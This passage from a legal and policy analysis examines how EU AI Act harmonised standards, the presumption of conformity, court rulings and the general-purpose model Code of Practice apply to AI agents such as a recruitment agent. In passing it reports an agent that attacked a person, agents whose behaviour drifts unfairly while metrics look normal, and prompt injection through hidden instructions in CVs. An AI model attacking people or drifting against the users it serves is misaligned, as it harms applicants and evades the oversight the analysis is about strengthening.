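The annex does not list Articles 12 (logs), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). Nannini and colleagues rely mainly on these articles when they argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift break the law. The annex includes risk management only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, which the provider has to show separately.

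Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to question. In its 2025 request for the AI Act standards, the European Commission describes Article 40 as creating a presumption for "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". Articles 17 and 72 are outside that range. On a literal reading, a provider that meets EN 18286 is presumed only to have prepared its technical documentation. The Commission presumably takes a broader view, since it requested a standard on quality management and cited the result. An authority is also unlikely to penalise a provider for following the standard. This could still matter in court if a provider challenged a fine by relying on a presumption that Article 40 does not clearly create.

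A provider that assesses its own recruitment agent must check that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the agent meets the essential requirements according to the technical documentation, and that the design process and monitoring match that documentation. EN 18286 helps mostly with the first check, and the provider still has to find its own evidence for the agent itself.

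### What authorities and courts can do about a weak standard

The European Court of Justice considered the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). A building company had used Irish Asphalt's crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The contract called for stone that met an Irish version of a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the European court could interpret that standard.

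The Court ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard becomes part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it. The Court can therefore decide what a clause of EN 18286 means, whatever the committee intended. The Court also ruled that the presumption in the law on construction products did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of adequate quality under Irish sales law. The same reasoning would probably apply to the AI Act. An employer that bought a recruitment agent whose behaviour drifted could then sue the seller for breach of contract, even if the seller had met every standard.

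EU member states have also long been able to object directly to a harmonised standard that "does not entirely satisfy the requirements" of the law it supports, and the European Parliament has had the same right since 2012. The Commission can then refuse to cite the standard, cite it with a restriction or withdraw an existing citation. If the future standard on human oversight did not cover agents that delegate work to other agents, a government could ask the Commission to state in the Official Journal that the standard gives no presumption of conformity for delegation, so that anyone relying on it would know about the gap.

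When a national authority restricts a product that breaks the AI Act, it must tell the Commission whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard were a cause. If the Commission agrees that they were, it must start the objection procedure. An authority can therefore find that a product breaks the law even though it conforms to a standard, but because of the presumption of conformity, the authority must produce evidence first.

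Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications, which are technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It can do this if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. It must also conclude that no cited standard covers the requirement and that none is likely to within a reasonable period. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, so the Commission's power to act now probably depends on how long it is reasonable to wait.

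A vague standard could make this power harder to use. If the Commission cited a standard that covered human oversight in general but not delegation, the standard would appear to cover the oversight requirement, and the Commission might have to restrict the citation before it could write specifications for agents.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. An authority that finds such a risk must require the provider or another responsible company to remove it within a set period. The authority doesn't have to prove that the system breaks a requirement or that a standard is defective. If it discovered the recruitment agent's treatment of career breaks, it could order the provider to correct it even if every document was in order. The article does not apply to agents outside the high-risk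 category, such as the one that attacked Shambaugh.

### Whether the presumption hides gaps

Together, these rules give authorities several ways to deal with a known gap in a standard. Critics of the presumption of conformity can reply that it makes authorities less likely to discover such gaps.

Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to ask whether the standard it followed dealt with its agent's memory. For recruitment and credit systems, this concern is about self-assessment rather than the standard, because the AI Act lets their providers assess themselves whether or not they use one. Without a standard, each provider would invent its own tests, and an authority would find it harder to compare them.

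It is stronger for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them. If a standard omitted the risks of an agent that used facial recognition, a provider that fully applied it could skip the outside assessment that might have caught the omission. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider must use an outside body for the restricted part, so a government that objected to the omission could restore the check.

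Another concern is that an official who receives a complaint will normally begin with the paperwork, asking for the technical documentation, checking which standards the provider applied and looking for a reason to go further. The Commission's language encourages this habit. In a reply recorded by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. That fairly describes how the presumption begins, but it leaves out that the presumption's coverage is limited and that it can be rebutted.

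Authorities can look beyond the documents by evaluating a system that they have good reason to consider risky, and by obtaining training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. But they may never have a reason to investigate a recruitment agent that drifts. In the earlier example, the monthly error rates looked normal and each rejected applicant saw only one decision. This problem has as much to do with authorities' staffing and the complaints they receive as with the presumption of conformity. A provider that had used no standard could also hand over documents that looked in order but concealed the drift.

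The most serious concern is that someone may assume a standard covers agent behaviours it never addresses. Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law, and those articles do not mention particular agent behaviours. Article 14, for example, requires effective human oversight but does not mention delegation or lasting memory. A committee could write a standard for a system that gives one recommendation at a time, list Article 14 as covered, and never consider an agent that passes half its work to other agents. The provider of such an agent could then claim the presumption of conformity for all of Article 14.

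Authorities can answer that claim by pointing to the limit in Article 40, since a standard that never deals with delegation arguably does not cover the oversight of delegated work. The draft of EN 18286 may offer a further safeguard. It requires a provider to list any essential requirement that its chosen standards do not fully cover, explain how it meets that requirement and provide objective evidence.

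For a provider that relies on cited standards, though, the duty to list these gaps depends on "restrictions documented in the Annexes" of those standards. The provider would have to document its own solution for delegation if the annex to the oversight standard contained a note about it, but could leave that part of its documentation empty if the committee had never thought of delegation. The safeguard therefore works mainly for gaps that a committee has noticed and admitted, as the drafters of the browser standard did with agents.

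This concern also remains, and it is the only one that the presumption itself creates. A provider that follows a broad standard can stop once it has met its clauses one by one, whereas a provider without a standard has to explain how its agent meets the whole of Article 14. Authorities could reduce the problem with little effort by asking providers of agents to state which of the agent's actions each standard addressed.

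### The standards still in development

The CEN-CENELEC draft lists the main unfinished standards for high-risk systems and the articles they support. The last column of this table gives a question that each standard would have to address for a recruitment agent.

| Draft standard | Subject | AI Act | An open question about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Which combinations of tools should the provider consider? |
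| prEN 18284 | Quality of data sets | Article 10 | Do the rules apply to memories that build up after sale? |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12–14 | Which actions need approval, and what must the log record? |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | How should the provider measure drift? |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Which attacks through CVs and emails must the provider test? |

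Other standards will support these with methods for managing bias, recording events and evaluating language software. A provider cannot assume that all of them will carry a presumption of conformity because, according to the draft, some will have no Annex ZA and the Official Journal will not cite them all.

EN 18286 took about four months to go from approval to citation. If the other standards take as long, the standards bodies would have to approve them by August 2027 for them to be cited before the first high-risk duties begin that December. Companies would still have very little time to use them.

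The Future Society's 2025 forecast, that the standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents, is therefore still unresolved. The draft of EN 18286 gives the forecast some support, because its rules on change and interaction are general and none are specific to agents. This is weak evidence about the other standards, because an agent's behaviour falls mostly under those. The forecast could also easily come true, since hardly any technical standard fully addresses the risks of a new technology. A more informative question is whether the finished standards contain tests for delegation, lasting memory and tools that an agent finds by itself.

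Outsiders have had trouble following the work. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Court of Justice had already ruled in a 2024 toy safety case that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards on request, because they are part of EU law. That ruling helps people read a standard after it has been cited, but anyone who wants the oversight standard to cover delegation needs to see the draft while the committee can still change it.

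### What Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to settle

Gardhouse and Oueslati propose that the Commission make sure the committee explicitly deals with agents. Their May 2026 article develops an earlier view of The Future Society, where both work, so it is not independent support for that view. They prioritise three subjects.

They argue that Article 14, on human oversight, treats stopping a system as straightforward, although an agent may already have placed an order or sent money by then, and there may be no safe state to return to. In their view, the Act relies too much on human attention and too little on technical tools such as automatic logs and alarms for unusual behaviour.

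The AI Act's data rules are written for a finite data set that the provider can check before sale. But an agent keeps collecting personal data as it works and carries it from one context to another. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask what good data management would mean for such an agent.

*Accuracy, consistency and robustness.* An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct answer to measure it against. They think robustness is a more useful idea for agents, but that the Act's interpretation of it is too narrow because it concentrates on technical backups and overlooks gradual shifts in an agent's goals.

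Human oversight seems the easiest of these to standardise. A committee could require a delay before any irreversible action, or a record of how to undo each reversible one, and a tester could check both. Article 14 of the Act permits this by letting providers build oversight measures into the system. Accuracy is harder, but testers can check parts of many open-ended tasks. Although nobody can say which family most deserves a flat, a tester can check whether the agent invented an income figure or ignored an application. A data management standard could specify how to divide and delete an agent's memory, but not whether a new use of someone's data is lawful, which depends on the GDPR.

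Some of their criticism of the Act goes too far. They say its list of attacks reflects older threats and does not fit prompt injection, but the list is not exhaustive, and Article 15 includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which describes hidden instructions in a CV fairly well. They also say only model providers must address misuse, while agent providers have just general cybersecurity duties, but a provider of a high-risk agent must assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as part of its risk management. In both cases the Act already imposes a duty, but providers lack an agreed way to perform it, which a standard can supply without new legislation.

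The fairness problem they raise is harder for a standard to solve. The Act would not require most private employers that use the recruitment agent to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that occasional assessments suit agents badly because agents' decisions can change with use. A standard could require the provider to monitor for bias continuously, but it could not add to the employer's duties.

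### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The language model inside the recruitment agent comes under separate rules, and its provider may have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, model providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only those who comply with the standard get a presumption of conformity. The Commission has not yet requested a standard for these models, so no model provider can have the presumption now. Nannini and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that following the Code gives a presumption of conformity.

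The Code still has some legal value. A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account commitments the provider made under the Code. But a signatory that follows the Code can only argue that it complies, and the Commission can reject that argument without having to rebut a presumption of compliance.

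The difference could matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the Code. If the Commission opens proceedings over the attacks during testing, each company could point to the risk assessments it made under the Code. The Commission could reply that those assessments were inadequate, without having to show that the Code itself was defective. A company that had followed a cited standard, however, could argue that the standard required nothing more.

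An employer also learns little about a recruitment agent from the model provider's signature on the Code. The Code deals with systemic risks, which are unlikely to include one company's unfair shortlists. The agent's provider has its own duties under the high-risk rules and cannot meet them by citing the model provider's commitments.

For model providers, Gardhouse and Oueslati prefer guidance from the AI Office to standards, because the duties already apply and are vague. They want the Office to explain which uses in agents a provider should foresee, what adequate protection against loss of control would look like for an agent, and how providers should deal with risks that arise only when agents interact and no single output is harmful. They say the Code acknowledges these interaction risks but does not explain what to do about them or whether model providers are responsible for them.

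Guidance could come sooner than a standard, since the AI Office does not need a committee's agreement to publish it. Guidance would not create a presumption of conformity either, and a court could disagree with it. But a model provider would at least learn whether the AI Office expects it to test agents in groups as well as individually.
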